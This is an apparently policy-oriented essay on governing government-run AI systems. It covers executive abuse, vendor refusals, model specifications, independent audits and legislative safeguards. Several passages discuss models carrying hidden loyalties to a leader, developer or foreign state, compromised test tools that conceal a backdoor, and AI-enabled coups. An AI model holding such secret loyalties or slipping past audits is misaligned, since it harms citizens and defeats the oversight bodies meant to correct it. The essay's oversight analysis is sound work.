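Suppose the ministry runs the model on its own computers, holds the weights, controls the filters and may use the system for any lawful purpose, so the vendor has no power left over it. A minister then wants to stop rent support in districts that voted for the opposition. The 400 caseworkers who used to decide claims could have refused or told a journalist, but now the minister needs only one engineer willing to add a line to the rules.

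The argument about coups probably applies more strongly to heads of government than to vendors. A head of government already has legal authority, police and soldiers, so obedient software would remove one of the remaining obstacles, whereas a company that controls some software still has no army and no claim to obedience. Davidson and colleagues treat AI systems that are loyal to a single leader as one of their main risks. The danger varies by country, however. A prime minister whom parliament can vote out next week faces a check that a company founder with a controlling share does not.

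The word "lawful" in an "any lawful use" clause provides less protection than it may seem to. The executive's lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a court can correct them only if somebody brings a case. The claimants in the opposition districts would see a refusal letter but not the code that caused it. On a classified network, the people affected may never learn that the system exists.

Government testing may not close the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that federal agencies have good reason to look for a model's hidden loyalty to its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president who directs them. The executive branch also controls much of the developers' business. It may never have to ask for anything improper, because a company that wants the next contract can guess what would please the officials who evaluate its model.

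There is some evidence of such pressure on other technology companies. During the pandemic, the Biden administration pressed social media firms to remove posts that it considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this had probably become unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. By contrast, a hidden loyalty to an elected leader remains speculative, with no publicly known case.

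A supplier's refusal can be a useful check. Goodwin and Salem credit Anthropic's resolve, rather than any law, with keeping the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. That gives the company a little too much credit, since the Pentagon could look for another developer. The refusal may have done more good by showing Congress, the courts and voters what the Pentagon wanted its contracts to allow. They might not have found out if every supplier had signed quietly.

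As a barrier, a refusal works only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of $n$ suppliers would independently refuse an abusive request with probability $q$, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$q^n.$$

If $q = 0.8$, the request fails 80% of the time with one supplier but only about 33% of the time with five. A second supplier is among the best protections against a vendor's leverage, but it also helps the executive find a company that will comply. An agency should still keep the second supplier, because a state shouldn't have to depend on one company's conscience, but the agency then needs some other check on how officials use the system.

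### Dividing control

One proposal for limiting the vendor without giving the executive full control is for developers to publish a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Officials and legislators could then see in advance whether a model is meant to refuse certain orders, and auditors could test the model against the document. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of openness, along with rules against using AI for a coup. A specification is easy to publish, but it describes how the developer intends the model to behave, and training may not have achieved that. The developer also writes the specification, so for government models a legislature might approve the parts on refusals.

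Independent audits would test whether the model follows the specification. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator inside the Government Accountability Office, or in a new body that the president doesn't control. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses and would report to Congress. Developers might welcome such an evaluator, since a company under pressure to plant a bias could answer that the evaluator might find it. By contrast, a December 2025 White House procurement memo lets vendors evaluate themselves, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026).

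An evaluator with enough access could catch problems that an ordinary customer would miss, though a clean result would still be weak evidence that nothing was hidden. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the system being tested, because a compromised tool could hide problems in a compromised model. The evaluator also needs to be politically independent. If the president's party controls Congress, a body that depends on Congress for its budget may be reluctant to embarrass the president.

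A legislature can bind every supplier and the executive at once, which no vendor can do. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or make the Pentagon certify that it doesn't use AI for them. They cite as precedent a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 that restricts federal purchases from certain Chinese companies. A ban would be stronger than certification, which relies on the Pentagon's account of its own conduct. A ban would also settle such questions in public, whereas Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted that "regulation-by-contract" would continue.

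Setting such limits through legislation is slow. Congress could put them in the annual defence authorisation act, but it had not finished the act for 2027 by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A legislature can also pass a bad law or fail to foresee a use. Goodwin and Salem therefore want career civil servants who understand the systems well enough to warn Congress early, and who can eventually build some of them. This would also reduce the state's dependence on vendors, which none of the other proposals does directly.

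For the benefits office, the legislature could require human review before the software ends anyone's support. Two officials who report to different managers would have to sign every change to the rules or the model's instructions, and neither the minister nor the vendor could dismiss them for refusing. The system would immediately send a copy of each change to the legislature's auditor, in a log that neither the ministry nor the vendor could edit. In an emergency, one official could put a rule into effect alone, but it would lapse after 14 days unless the other official signed too.
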